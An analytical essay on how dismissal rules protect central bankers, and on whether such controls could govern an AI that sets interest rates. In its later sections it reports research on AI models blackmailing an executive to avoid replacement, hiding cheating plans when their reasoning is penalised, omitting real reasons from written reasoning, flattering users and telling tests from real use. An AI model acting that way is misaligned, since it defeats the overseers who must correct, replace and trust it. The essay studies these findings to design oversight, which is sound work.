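So far, the right to a hearing has protected Cook mainly by delaying her removal. The rate-setting committee has held ten scheduled meetings since the president announced her dismissal, and she still has her seat. But the Court did not say that the hearing must be conducted by someone independent of the president, so her protection will ultimately depend on how strictly judges review the cause for dismissal. Her refusal is also risky, because the committee has reserved the right to hold it against her,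 and a court might later decide that she had her chance to respond.

A president can also put pressure on an official without dismissing them. In November 2025 federal prosecutors opened a criminal investigation into Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, over his testimony to Congress about the cost of renovating its headquarters. Powell had resisted the president's demands for much lower interest rates. The Justice Department dropped the investigation in April 2026 without charging him. *Cook* concerned the post of governor, and Good Authority points out that the law does not explicitly protect the chair's position as chair, which lasts only four years at a time.

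### Turkey, 2019–2025

In Turkey, President Erdoğan removed central bank governors until one complied. The central bank law made price stability the bank's primary aim, and the bank and the government had agreed on an inflation target of 5%. Erdoğan said publicly that high interest rates cause inflation, though nearly all economists think they reduce it. After Turkey adopted a presidential system in 2018, he could appoint and dismiss governors by decree.

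| Governor | In office | Policy rate, start to end | Latest annual inflation at departure | How the tenure ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murat Çetinkaya | April 2016 – July 2019 | 7.5% to 24% | 15.7% | Erdoğan dismissed him |
| Murat Uysal | July 2019 – November 2020 | 24% to 10.25% | 11.9% | Erdoğan dismissed him |
| Naci Ağbal | November 2020 – March 2021 | 10.25% to 19% | 15.6% | Erdoğan dismissed him |
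| Şahap Kavcıoğlu | March 2021 – June 2023 | 19% to 8.5% | 39.6% | Erdoğan replaced him |
| Hafize Gaye Erkan | June 2023 – February 2024 | 8.5% to 45% | 64.8% | She resigned |

Erdoğan said openly that Çetinkaya had ignored instructions to cut rates. Ağbal had been governor for four months when Erdoğan dismissed him, two days after he raised the rate from 17% to 19%. When the currency markets reopened, the lira fell by as much as 15%. His successor, Kavcıoğlu, waited until September 2021, then began cutting rates even though inflation was above 19%. In October Erdoğan dismissed three other members of the rate-setting committee. The lira lost about 44% of its value against the dollar that year, which made imports much more expensive.

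Turkey's official inflation rate peaked at 85.5% in October 2022. Energy prices were rising everywhere after Russia invaded Ukraine, so the dismissals cannot explain all of it. But euro-area inflation peaked in the same month at only about an eighth of Turkey's rate.

Erdoğan won re-election in May 2023 and then reversed the policy. He appointed Mehmet Şimşek, a former finance minister whom investors trusted, to run the economy, and Erkan to run the central bank. She and her successor, Fatih Karahan, raised the rate from 8.5% to 50% by March 2024. Inflation reached a second peak of about 75% in May 2024 and had fallen to about 31% by December 2025, still six times the target.

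Interest rates had to rise so much partly because nobody could be sure how long the new policy would last. A president who has dismissed a governor for raising rates can do it again, so people setting prices and wages have reason to expect more inflation.

Shinzo Abe also chose a central banker who shared his aims, but he had told voters what he wanted and made the appointment as the previous governor's term was ending. Erdoğan dismissed governors before their terms ended for pursuing a target that his own government had agreed to and never withdrew.

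### Argentina, 2010

In December 2009 President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner ordered Argentina's central bank to hand over about $6.6 billion of its foreign reserves so that the government could repay debts. The bank's president, Martín Redrado, refused, and on 7 January 2010 she dismissed him by decree. The bank's charter required her to consult a congressional committee first. The next day a judge reinstated Redrado and blocked the transfer.

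The reprieve lasted about three weeks. Police stopped Redrado from entering the bank, and on 29 January he resigned, eight months before his term ended. The congressional committee then advised removing him. His successor, Mercedes Marcó del Pont, used new decrees to transfer reserves to the government within a month of taking over. In 2012 Congress rewrote the charter to give the bank more goals and let it lend more to the government.

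The courts and the charter delayed the dismissal, as they have in Cook's case, but the government still got the money and a more cooperative bank. Argentines also had trouble judging the results because the government had interfered with the national statistics office since 2007. Official inflation in 2010 was about 11%, while private economists estimated about 25%. Outsiders can use a published inflation figure to monitor a central bank only if the politicians who dismiss governors cannot also change the figure.

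### Do dismissals raise inflation?

*Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) counted how often countries changed their central bank governor between 1950 and 1989. The average ranged from 0.03 changes a year in Iceland, or one every 33 years, to 0.93 in Argentina, or one about every 13 months. The paper suggests that more than about one change every four or five years is a sign of dependence, because governors then leave about as often as governments do.

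The link between turnover of central bank governors and inflation in developing countries proved fragile. *Does Central Bank Independence Really Matter?* (de Haan and Kooi, 2000) found that in the 1980s the link depended on a few countries with very high inflation. *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose Their Job?* (Dreher, Sturm and de Haan, 2008) examined 137 countries from 1970 to 2004 and found that high inflation makes a change of governor more likely.

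Central bank governors may be fired for failing to control inflation or for trying to control it. To tell these cases apart, *Replacing a "Disobedient" Central Bank Governor with a "Docile" One* (Vuletin and Zhu, 2011) separates early departures in which an ally of the government took over from those in which someone else did. Inflation rose mainly when an ally took over. Turkey fits this pattern well, since inflation soared after Erdoğan replaced Ağbal with Kavcıoğlu. The study does not prove that such replacements cause inflation, because a government that installs an ally may also be planning to spend more, which could raise inflation under any governor.

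### Pressure that stops short of dismissal

Politicians can threaten governors far more often than they fire them. In *Political Pressure on Central Banks* (2021), the economist Carola Binder used analysts' regular country reports to track reported political pressure on central banks in 118 countries from 2010 to 2018. In a typical year, about a tenth of the banks were under pressure, almost always to loosen monetary policy, and strong legal independence did not prevent it. Inflation tended to be higher after pressure. Her method misses whatever politicians say in private, and analysts may look for pressure more carefully where inflation is already a problem.

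Thomas Drechsel's *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024) uses private contacts instead. He searched archives for every recorded meeting and call between US presidents and Fed officials from 1933 to 2016. Richard Nixon had about 160 and Bill Clinton had six. But presidents also talk to the Fed during crises for good reasons, so frequent contact in a given year doesn't necessarily mean pressure.

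To isolate political pressure, Drechsel relied on one case, documented in tapes and diaries, in which Nixon pushed the Fed's chair, Arthur Burns, to loosen policy before the 1972 election. Drechsel's statistical model is constrained to attribute the surge in contacts at that time mainly to political pressure. It then estimates how the economy behaves after similar surges. Pressure half as strong as Nixon's, sustained for six months, eventually raised the price level by roughly 8% without increasing output. This is consistent with what the inflation-bias model predicts.

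This result depends heavily on one president and needs some caution, especially because Nixon also imposed wage and price controls and oil prices soared soon afterwards. The law did not let Nixon remove a governor over policy, and he never dismissed Burns, but this for-cause protection did not prevent the pressure that Drechsel measured.

Investors also seem to take threats seriously. Bianchi, Kind and Kung (2019), in *Threats to Central Bank Independence*, studied how prices of interest-rate futures, which reflect the rates traders expect, changed within minutes of President Trump's first-term tweets criticizing the Fed. The tweets lowered expected rates by about 0.1 percentage points in total, although Trump dismissed no Fed officials.

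### Two ways for a removal rule to fail

Dismissal rules can make officials too hard to remove. In May 1922, under pressure from the Allies, Germany made its central bank, the Reichsbank, legally independent of the government. Its president, Rudolf Havenstein, held his post for life. He kept printing money through the hyperinflation of 1923, refused the government's request to resign, and stayed in office until he died that November. The government's own deficits were driving the inflation, so a better banker might not have stopped it alone. But ministers who wanted to end it had to appoint a special currency commissioner and set up a separate bank to issue new money.

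In a milder case, Latvian authorities arrested the central bank governor, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, in 2018 on suspicion of bribery and barred him from his duties. EU law allows a member state to remove the head of its central bank only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions for the job. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the ban because Latvia had not given the court enough evidence. Rimšēvičs returned to work and finished his term. In December 2023 a Latvian court convicted him, and he appealed.

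The opposite failure is a rule that lets politicians dismiss officials for obeying their mandate, as Erdoğan dismissed Ağbal. Stricter limits on dismissal help prevent this but make cases like Havenstein's more likely.

Linking dismissal to a published target, as New Zealand did in 1989, would mean that officials lose their jobs only for missing the target. This seems to avoid the dilemma only if someone other than the politician who dismisses an official chooses the successor, or can at least reject the politician's choice. Turkish inflation was three times its target when Erdoğan dismissed Çetinkaya, so under such a rule he could have fired the governor for letting inflation get too high, and then appointed someone who would let it go higher. In the United States, the Senate can reject nominees for Fed governor, so a president who removed Cook would still need its consent to fill her seat.

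## Which of these controls could be applied to an AI that held such authority?

Milton Friedman liked to say that a computer could replace the Federal Reserve, by which he meant a simple program that applied his money-growth rule. The program would have no discretion, so Congress could supervise it by checking the arithmetic. An AI system that set interest rates by weighing the evidence would have discretion, as central bankers do, and would need its own controls. No country has given an AI system that power, but there is some experience with AI in lesser roles.

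### Computers as central bankers

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Central Banker* (2020), the economists Jon Danielsson, Robert Macrae and Andreas Uthemann asked which of a central bank's jobs an AI could do. They thought it would be good at routine supervision, such as checking whether a bank follows the rules, because the rules are written down and data are plentiful. They worried much more about using it in financial crises, which are rare and tend to start where nobody was looking, so past data are a poor guide to the next one. People may also come to trust a system because it does routine work well, and then give it jobs that its record doesn't show it can do. A system that responds predictably is also easier for speculators to exploit.

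Setting interest rates falls between routine supervision and crisis management. The target is clear and the data are public, but the Bank of England's committee has made about 300 rate decisions since 1997, which is very few to learn from.

Researchers have used language models to simulate the Fed's rate-setting committee. In *FedSight AI* (2025), Hou, Rao and colleagues had several AI agents read economic indicators and the Fed's reports on regional conditions, debate the options and vote. The agents predicted the Fed's decisions in 2023 and 2024 with 93.75% accuracy, which would be fifteen of the sixteen scheduled meetings. The Fed left rates unchanged at nine of those meetings, so a program that always predicted no change would have scored 56%. *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs* (2025) describes a similar system in which each agent has its own leaning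 towards higher or lower rates.

These systems predict what a committee will decide, which is different from choosing well. A perfect imitation of the Fed would have kept rates near zero throughout 2021, which the Fed's critics think was a mistake. A language model's training data may also include accounts of past meetings, which would make predicting those meetings an easy test. And an imitation can copy officials' weaknesses. When Sophia Kazinnik and Tara Sinclair added political pressure to a simulated Fed meeting in *FOMC In Silico* (2025), the agents disagreed more.

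### Risk scores in court

A Wisconsin judge cited scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, when sentencing Eric Loomis to six years in prison. Prosecutors had accused Loomis in 2013 of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied involvement in the shooting but pleaded guilty to the lesser charges of fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk, and Loomis objected that he could not check the scores because the program's maker kept the formula secret.

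In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, partly because the judge had other reasons for it and would have imposed it anyway. The court required that judges be warned that the formula is secret, that the scores are based on groups rather than the individual, and that some studies suggest the program may treat minority offenders unfairly. It therefore relied on the human judge as the main control. But it is hard for a judge to know how much to discount a score when nobody in the courtroom has seen the formula.

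Testing by outsiders was a better control. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county with whether they reoffended over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly rated nearly 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, but less than 24% of white defendants. The company replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims were broadly correct, and researchers then proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score can be fair in both senses.

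Somebody therefore had to choose between two kinds of fairness, and no legislature had made that choice. It was hidden in a commercial product until outsiders could compare thousands of scores with outcomes. Few judges decide enough similar cases for anyone to measure their errors this precisely.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would join his cabinet and make public tenders "100% incorruptible". Diella had started that January as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's website for public services.

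The title gave Diella no legal power. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that the decree approving the cabinet did not list Diella as a member and made Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". Albania's constitution requires ministers to be natural persons. Semini's *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (2025) reports that Diella's avatar answered, in a video shown to parliament, that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood". A month later, DW found no evidence that the system was making decisions.

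Albania's procurement law gives AI a modest role. Brojka (2026) explains in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* that amendments passed in 2024 allow AI to help draft tender documents, support digital auctions, freeze and unfreeze a tender after a complaint, and monitor contracts. The amendments do not expressly allow AI to choose the winner, and the law names no institution as liable for the system's errors. Brojka also expected the government to buy a different AI system for procurement, in which case Diella would never do the job Rama announced for it.

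The agency that built Diella would probably buy that system too. Prosecutors have charged the agency's director and deputy director over an alleged scheme to rig tenders in return for kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Diella's development was not among those tenders, and as of August 2026 prosecutors had not indicted anyone.

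The case illustrates a danger that Kayser-Bril described in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, soon after Rama's announcement. An official who fixes a tender risks discovery, but if a program that nobody can inspect picks the winner, somebody could alter its code or training data to favour one bidder and leave no trace. The people running the system could also still take bribes. Verfassungsblog's *Accession by Algorithm* (2026) points out that in January 2026 those people answered only to the prime minister's office and executive agencies, and that no parliamentary committee was responsible for the system. It recommends independent audits, a public register of government AI systems and a law setting out who is responsible for what those systems do.

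The government still calls Diella a minister. On 17 November 2026 it used a video of the avatar to present a plan for centralizing public purchasing. In the video, quoted in JavaNews.al's *Më pak burokraci* (2026), the avatar described its work as helping people use e-Albania, with more than 3 million interactions and 160,000 documents since January 2025.

Diella is therefore nearly the opposite of an insulated authority. It holds a high office but has no power of its own, and the prime minister controls it completely.

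### Would the law allow an AI to decide?

In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), the legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued that American agencies could lawfully let algorithms make some decisions. Courts distrust handing public power to private parties, who may use it for their own benefit, but an algorithm has no business interests. It also needs a goal stated in mathematical terms, which is far more precise than the "intelligible principle" that Congress must give an agency. When a decision affects an individual's rights, courts weigh the person's interest, the risk of error and the cost of better procedures, and an accurate algorithm can do well on that test. An agency could explain a decision by disclosing the algorithm's purpose, the data it used and how well it performed in trials.

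This argument suits the algorithms of 2017 better than today's language models. A program that predicts which restaurants will fail an inspection has a goal that a court can read. A language model that sets interest rates would get its priorities partly from training, and they aren't written down in any single formula. Coglianese and Lehr also assumed that human officials would choose the goal and stay in charge of the system. Their case is good for an algorithm that an agency can switch off at any time, but it is much weaker if the law protects the AI from the agency.

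*Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) makes an insulated AI harder to defend in the United States. If the president must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises executive power, Congress could hardly give the FTC's powers to a system the president could not remove. The Constitution's rules on appointing officers are also written for people, so an AI would probably have to act through a human officer who formally adopted its decisions.

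Other countries have faced the same problem on a smaller scale. Since 2017 German law has allowed agencies to issue fully automated decisions only where legislation permits it and the decision involves no discretion or judgement. This covers a simple tax assessment but would exclude setting an interest rate, which is almost entirely a matter of judgement. An Australian court held in *Pintarich* (2018) that a computer-generated letter from the tax office was not a legal decision, because no official had reached a conclusion. Some Australian statutes avoid this difficulty by treating a computer's decision as the minister's own. This gives people someone to sue, though the minister may know nothing about the decision. *The Digital Gorilla* observes that the legal standards for delegating power and giving reasons are still tied to human officials.

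Caputo draws five lessons from administrative law for delegating decisions about AI governance to AI systems, and they could apply to other decisions too:

1. An overseer can balance an agent's competence against the risk that it pursues the wrong aims, without giving up either competence or control entirely.
2. Each delegation should have a specific, limited purpose. Humans should decide some questions themselves or supervise them closely, such as the military use of autonomous AI.
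3. Where overseers cannot judge a decision, they can require a proper procedure and the true reasons.
4. The public should take part, and the AI should have to consider and answer what people say.
5. Relying on someone more expert is not always a mistake.

Caputo also suggests that an AI might eventually be easier to oversee than an agency. Human psychology has changed little, so the conflict between an agency's competence and its loyalty has too, but researchers can improve both an AI's loyalty and the tools for inspecting it. This is a hope about future research, and Caputo calls the analysis preliminary.

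The lessons on procedure and public participation come from agencies that write rules, such as the car safety regulator. Hardly any of those procedures apply to setting interest rates, so a government that copied the central bank model for an AI would be choosing the model with the fewest procedural checks.

### How people react to delegation

Even a lawful delegation could leave people feeling that nobody they can influence is in charge. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested this on about 1,200 people in the United Kingdom. They read short descriptions of tax administration, welfare decisions and bail assessments. In some versions people did the work, and in others an AI did it, with benefits such as greater efficiency. Some of the AI versions added a warning that the government would come to depend on the system, that nobody could easily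 challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

Without a warning, the AI versions raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but they also increased people's sense of losing control by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. With a warning, trust fell below its level in the version about human staff. When the warning concerned dependence, the sense of losing control rose to 5.43, from 4.14 in the human version, and 82% of people scored above the midpoint of the scale, compared with 45% in the human version.

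The increase among participants who read no warning is more informative, because they had read only good things about the AI. The larger increases are harder to interpret because the experiment compared an AI with a serious flaw to human officials with no stated flaws. People might react just as badly to a description of officials whom nobody can understand, challenge or replace, and central bankers come fairly close to that description.

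In an experiment, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020) asked 572 people to judge EU policymaking by politicians alone, by an AI alone, and by both together. Participants tended to see decisions by an AI alone as illegitimate. They rated the process and results of joint decisions about as highly as those of decisions by politicians alone, but thought politicians alone gave citizens more of a say. Politicians who shared decisions with an AI might therefore keep much of the public's support, but the AI would have no insulated authority.

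### Giving an AI the committee's nine votes

If Parliament gave an AI system all nine votes on the Bank of England's rate-setting committee and left the rest of the 1998 Act unchanged, the Treasury could still set the 2% inflation target every year. But the Act also requires the Bank to support growth and employment, as long as this doesn't conflict with price stability, and it doesn't specify how many jobs a quicker return to 2% is worth. The committee's nine members now settle that by voting. With an AI, either somebody would have to choose λ, the weight on output in the model of inflation bias, or the country would have to accept whatever weight the system's training produced.

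Choosing the weight openly would let Parliament remove the source of the model's inflation bias, which no human appointment can do. The bias comes from k, the amount by which society would like output to exceed its normal level. Parliament could ask for a system with the public's own λ of 0.5 but with k set to zero, so that it never tried to push output above normal. Average inflation would then be zero, and after a shock of −3 inflation would rise to 1% while output fell by 2%. This matches the result of Walsh's ideal contract without anyone having to design a penalty.

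A government has to look for a central banker who already has the right preferences. It could have somewhat more control over a language model's preferences, but developers can only train the model towards an aim and then test how closely it follows that aim.

Those tests, which no candidate for governor has ever taken, would replace much of the appointment process. Examiners could present the system with a thousand imaginary economies and work out its priorities from its choices. In the model, they could calculate λ for a system with k = 0 by dividing the rise in inflation after a shock by the fall in output. If inflation rises by one point and output falls by two, λ is 0.5. A result of 0.1 would show Parliament that the system was a much more conservative banker than it had specified. The examiners would have to repeat the test after every update, since an updated model may behave like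 a new appointee.

Repeating a test exactly takes some engineering. In September 2025 the company Thinking Machines asked a language model the same question 1,000 times, using settings that should always have produced the same answer, and got 80 different answers. After its engineers changed how the computer grouped calculations, all 1,000 answers were identical.

It is harder to be sure that a system will behave in office as it did in the examination. Needham and colleagues' *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) asked models to tell tests from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did much better than chance, though not quite as well as people. Human candidates also know when they are being interviewed, but interviewers don't treat the interview as a measurement. Examiners could make the imaginary economies harder to recognize as tests by using real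 data that the system had not seen.

Nine copies of one model would also not check one another as the committee's nine members do. The simulations of the Fed give some copies a preference for higher rates and others a preference for lower ones, which produces a debate but does not remove any blind spot the copies share. Using models from different companies would help less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors. Human economists share mistakes too, as the inflation of 2021 suggests, but the Bank's committee included dissenters whose arguments MPs could use.

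### Reasons and hearings

An AI could publish far more about each decision than the committee's members now do, including every piece of data it received and the reasoning it wrote out before deciding. The Bank could also record every message that reached the system, which would make private pressure harder to hide. Drechsel had to search archives for records of presidents' contacts with the Fed.

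The reasoning a model writes out may not be what produced its answer. Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic demonstrated this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave two models multiple-choice questions, sometimes with a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models have replaced both, but any AI that omitted the deciding reason would not meet the *Chenery* principle, which requires a court to judge an agency by its actual reasons.

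People also give reasons that are not the real ones, sometimes without knowing it. But an examiner can rerun an AI's decision with a piece of information removed, which is impossible with a human governor who has already heard it. Suppose the system raises the rate to 4% a few days after a speech in which the chancellor calls for restraint, and its published reasons do not mention the speech. The examiner can delete the speech from the data and repeat the decision. If the system now chooses 4.25%, the speech affected the original decision even though the published reasons omitted it.

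Overseers could also spoil this evidence by penalizing the system for what it reveals. In another 2025 experiment, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalized a model during training whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. The model often went on cheating but stopped writing down the plan. The prospect of published transcripts similarly discouraged open disagreement at the Fed. To use the system's reasoning to detect problems, the Bank would have to stop developers from training the system to produce reasoning that looks good.

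A parliamentary hearing is harder to reproduce. An AI could answer every MP at length, without the time limits that hamper the European Parliament's committee. But a language model may tell questioners what they want to hear. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. An MP who pressed such a system hard enough might get it to admit a mistake it had not made. The video of Diella's avatar in parliament was not a hearing, because MPs could not question a recording.

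Accountability in Bovens's sense also requires that somebody can face consequences, so a human official would still have to attend. The official could fairly answer for how the Bank tested the system, why it accepted an update and whether it investigated warnings. It would be much less fair to blame them for an interest rate that the law forbade anyone at the Bank to change.

### Overruling and replacing the system

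The Treasury's emergency power over the Bank would need little redrafting. Ministers could still order a different rate, and the system would treat it as fixed. But such an order might become too easy politically. Canadian ministers risk the governor's resignation if they issue a directive, whereas an AI has no reputation to protect by resigning. Parliament could compensate by adopting a procedure like Australia's, which makes the minister accept responsibility in public.

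In Lohmann's model, the threat of an override makes a central banker respond more to large shocks. An AI would react to that threat only if its aims gave it a reason to avoid being overruled. Giving it such a reason would be risky, because it could also avoid being overruled by overstating the danger in its forecasts. Parliament would do better to write the stronger response to large shocks into the AI's mandate.

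Dismissing an official removes a poor decision-maker and warns the others. Replacing an AI with another version only removes the poor decision-maker, since there is no reason to think that fear of losing a job, a salary or the esteem of colleagues would improve an AI's conduct. One advantage is that an AI has no career to advance, whereas the Bank's outside members may vote with reappointment in mind.

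However, an AI may act to keep its position, as an official might, even though it has no career to protect. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., Anthropic, 2025) placed sixteen models in a fictional company. In one scenario, the model could read emails revealing that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs. The researchers had designed the situation to leave few other options, so the result shows that a model can act this way but is weak evidence of how often it would in ordinary work.

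The rule against dismissing officials over policy would have to become a rule against altering the system over policy. Erdoğan dismissed Ağbal publicly, and the lira plunged. A minister who could have someone edit an AI's instructions might get the same change in policy without anyone noticing. Such edits are easy to make. In May 2025, someone at xAI changed the instructions of its chatbot, Grok, without authorization, and Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. Users noticed within hours because the replies were so strange, but an interest rate a quarter of a point too low would look normal.

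Parliament could require public notice, published reasons and a delay before any change to the system's aims, instructions or training took effect. An urgent repair would need a faster route, perhaps with the rate frozen in the meantime. Somebody would also have to enforce these rules. The American rules on dismissal came before the courts because William Humphrey's executor sued for his salary and Lisa Cook sued to keep her job. An AI has no salary to claim and no standing to sue. Unless Parliament gave someone else, such as the Treasury Committee, the right to sue, nobody could take a minister to court for breaking the rules.

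## Does oversight still work when the AI is far more capable than its overseers?

Almost every control that Parliament could place on an AI needs somebody who can recognize a bad decision. An examiner has to know what a sensible interest rate would be in an imaginary economy, and an MP has to notice when an answer is evasive. Rost argues that democratic theory as a whole depends on this ability and assumes that those who hold power and those who oversee them have roughly comparable minds. He thinks nobody has needed to examine this assumption because it has always held.

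### Six requirements

Rost tests the assumption with six requirements drawn from political theory and AI safety research. An institution should be able to justify its power to the people it governs (legitimacy) and answer for its conduct (accountability). Humans should be able to correct it or shut it down (corrigibility). People should be able to contest its decisions, so that it does not dominate them. It should do only what lower levels of government cannot (subsidiarity). Its failure should not bring down the rest of the system (resilience).

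He applies each requirement to an existing case, then to an imaginary one. The imaginary authority is an AI far more capable than any human institution at most of the work of government, but its constitution confines it to one task, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. Humans keep every other power, can suspend or replace the AI, and must periodically renew its authority. He assumes that the AI at least tries to carry out its mandate, so any failures he finds would occur even if its aims were good.

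| Requirement | Existing case | Result in that case | What might repair the AI's failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | COMPAS risk scores | Partly fails, since the formula stayed secret | New political theory |
| Accountability | Central banks | Largely succeeds | Technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Roman dictators | Worked while Roman society could enforce it | Technical progress |
| Non-domination | European Commission | Many formal checks, little political contest | New political theory |
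| Subsidiarity | EU national parliaments | A real check, but only advisory | Institutional design |
| Resilience | Financial regulation after 2008 | More safeguards, but limited reform | Institutional design |

The subsidiarity case shows how demanding the test is. National parliaments have eight weeks to object that a proposed EU law covers a matter that should be left to member states. If the objections reach a third of the parliaments' votes, the European Commission must review the proposal, but it may still go ahead. In 2012, objections from twelve parliaments reached that threshold over a proposal on the right to collective action. The Commission did not accept the objection, but withdrew the proposal, saying that it lacked support among governments. Rost concludes that the check worked only because the politics already favoured withdrawal.

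The imaginary AI has trouble meeting all six requirements. Technical progress might address two of these problems. Better tools for inspecting an AI could restore much of its accountability, and engineers might find a way to make it accept correction. They could train it to value being corrected, though that assumes they can already give an AI the aims they want. They could also build constraints it cannot get around, but nobody has shown how to do this for such a capable system. Rost also leaves open the possibility that the AI would decide for itself to accept correction for the sake of human trust.

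He calls the other four failures structural, because they would remain in any version of the imaginary authority. Institutional design might still help with two of them. Several AIs that checked one another would remove the single point of failure, and independent reviewers could police the limits of the mandate. He thinks political theory has no answer yet for the other two, legitimacy and non-domination. Public reason requires justifications that citizens can assess, and Pettit's test requires that citizens can contest decisions, but neither was designed for a ruler whose reasoning no citizen could follow.

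Rost considers failing any one of the six requirements enough to reject a proposal, but he admits that existing institutions don't fully satisfy all six. Failing a requirement therefore doesn't by itself distinguish an AI from the European Commission. His argument about how the failures are connected is stronger.

### Three checks with one weakness

Bovens defines accountability as disclosure, justification and possible sanctions. In a central bank, each of these can make up for weakness in another. The ECB doesn't publish individual votes, but members of the European Parliament can question its president, and governments can choose someone different when the term ends.

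A very large capability gap would weaken all three checks at once. Publishing the AI's reasoning achieves little if nobody can understand it, a justification doesn't help if the people who hear it can't judge whether it is good, and nobody will impose a sanction for a mistake that nobody has noticed. Rost's central claim is that all three checks depend on the overseers' ability to judge the system's work independently, so they all fail if the overseers lose that ability.

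Suppose each of three checks misses 20% of serious failures. If the misses are independent, all three checks would miss the same failure 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time, so 8 out of 1,000 serious failures would escape. If every miss has the same cause, the three checks together would miss 20%, or 200 out of 1,000, which is no better than one check alone.

Even a partly shared cause can greatly increase the share of failures that every check misses. Suppose that 10% of serious failures are beyond anyone's understanding, so all three checks miss them. Each check independently misses one in nine of the remaining failures, so it still misses 20% overall. All three now miss about 10.1% of failures, more than twelve times the 0.8% they would all miss if they were fully independent. Adding more checks could never bring this below 10%.

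### Hidden reasoning and reasoning beyond human grasp

Overseers may fail to understand a decision because the reasoning is hidden from them or because no human could follow it. The formula behind COMPAS was a trade secret, but a statistician who saw it could have understood it, so disclosure could solve that problem. With a language model, researchers have the whole model, but much of its reasoning is still hidden because they lack good tools for interpreting it. Better tools might solve this.

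Reasoning is incomprehensible if people could not follow it even with complete access to it and perfect tools. Rost thinks only incomprehensible reasoning creates a structural problem for legitimacy. He expects a superintelligent authority to normally reason this way, because an AI restricted to reasoning that humans can follow would lose the advantage that led people to appoint it.

Research on chess gives some reason to think that people can learn some of what makes an AI superhuman. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted new concepts from AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman by playing against itself. Four top grandmasters studied positions illustrating these concepts, and all four got better at solving such positions. But they were among the best chess players in the world, and learning a few concepts from a program is much easier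 than checking all its decisions.

Reasoning can also be simple at every step and still too large for anyone to follow. *The Threat of Algocracy* (Danaher, 2016) gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item wherever there is free space and records the location. Everyone understands that this is meant to save space, and anyone could follow how a single item is placed, but no worker could find a particular book without the software. Danaher fears that governments will begin with systems that people can follow and gradually grow dependent on ones they can't.

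The answer depends largely on how often an AI's reasoning is truly incomprehensible. Rost accepts that if the reasoning is merely hidden, the failure of legitimacy is an engineering problem and doesn't require new political theory.

### Influencing the evidence

Overseers who cannot follow an agent's reasoning may still judge its results, but the agent can influence how those results look. Central banks are already suspected of this when their own economists study asset purchases. *Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) compared 54 studies of such purchases. Every paper by central bank researchers reported a statistically significant effect on output, but only half of the academic papers did. Central bank researchers who reported larger effects on output also had better careers afterwards. An estimate one standard deviation larger was associated with a gain of about half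 a rank, such as half the step from economist to senior economist.

Weale and Wieladek (2023), in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, replied that a few extreme estimates had distorted the comparison. With methods less sensitive to such estimates, most of the differences in effect size were no longer statistically significant. Weale and Wieladek were not neutral, since they had written one of the 54 studies while at the Bank of England. But they confirmed that central bank researchers used more positive language and that larger estimates went with better careers. The evidence that researchers were rewarded for larger estimates is therefore stronger than the evidence that the estimates were biased.

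Outsiders could have this argument because academic economists can study asset purchases too. They would have more trouble with an AI that understood the economy far better than they did. Suppose the AI sets the interest rate at 4% and inflation returns to 2%. Parliament wants to know whether 3.5% would have achieved the same result with 100,000 fewer people out of work. Nobody can observe what would have happened at 3.5%, so someone has to estimate it with a model, and the AI has the best one.

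Even an honest AI could satisfy a measure without serving its purpose. The British consumer price index leaves out most of the cost of buying a home, so a system told only to keep that index rising at 2% a year might choose a policy that let house prices double. People would notice house prices, but they might miss a subtler difference between the index and what they care about. Rost sees a regress here, because overseers need good measures to judge the AI, but if it is far enough ahead of them, only the AI may understand whether the measures are still good.

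### Borrowing expertise

One objection is that legislators oversee central banks even though they have never been able to check the banks' models. The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee's *Making an independent Bank of England work better* (2023) supports this. The committee concluded that the Bank had wrongly forecast in 2021 that high inflation would be temporary, partly because too few people challenged its models. It wanted an outside review to explain the value of models that seldom predict anything except inflation returning to 2%. The governor, Andrew Bailey, replied that the Bank used several models and that policymakers adjusted the results. He said they had departed from the model because, unadjusted, it would have forecast a very rapid fall in inflation.

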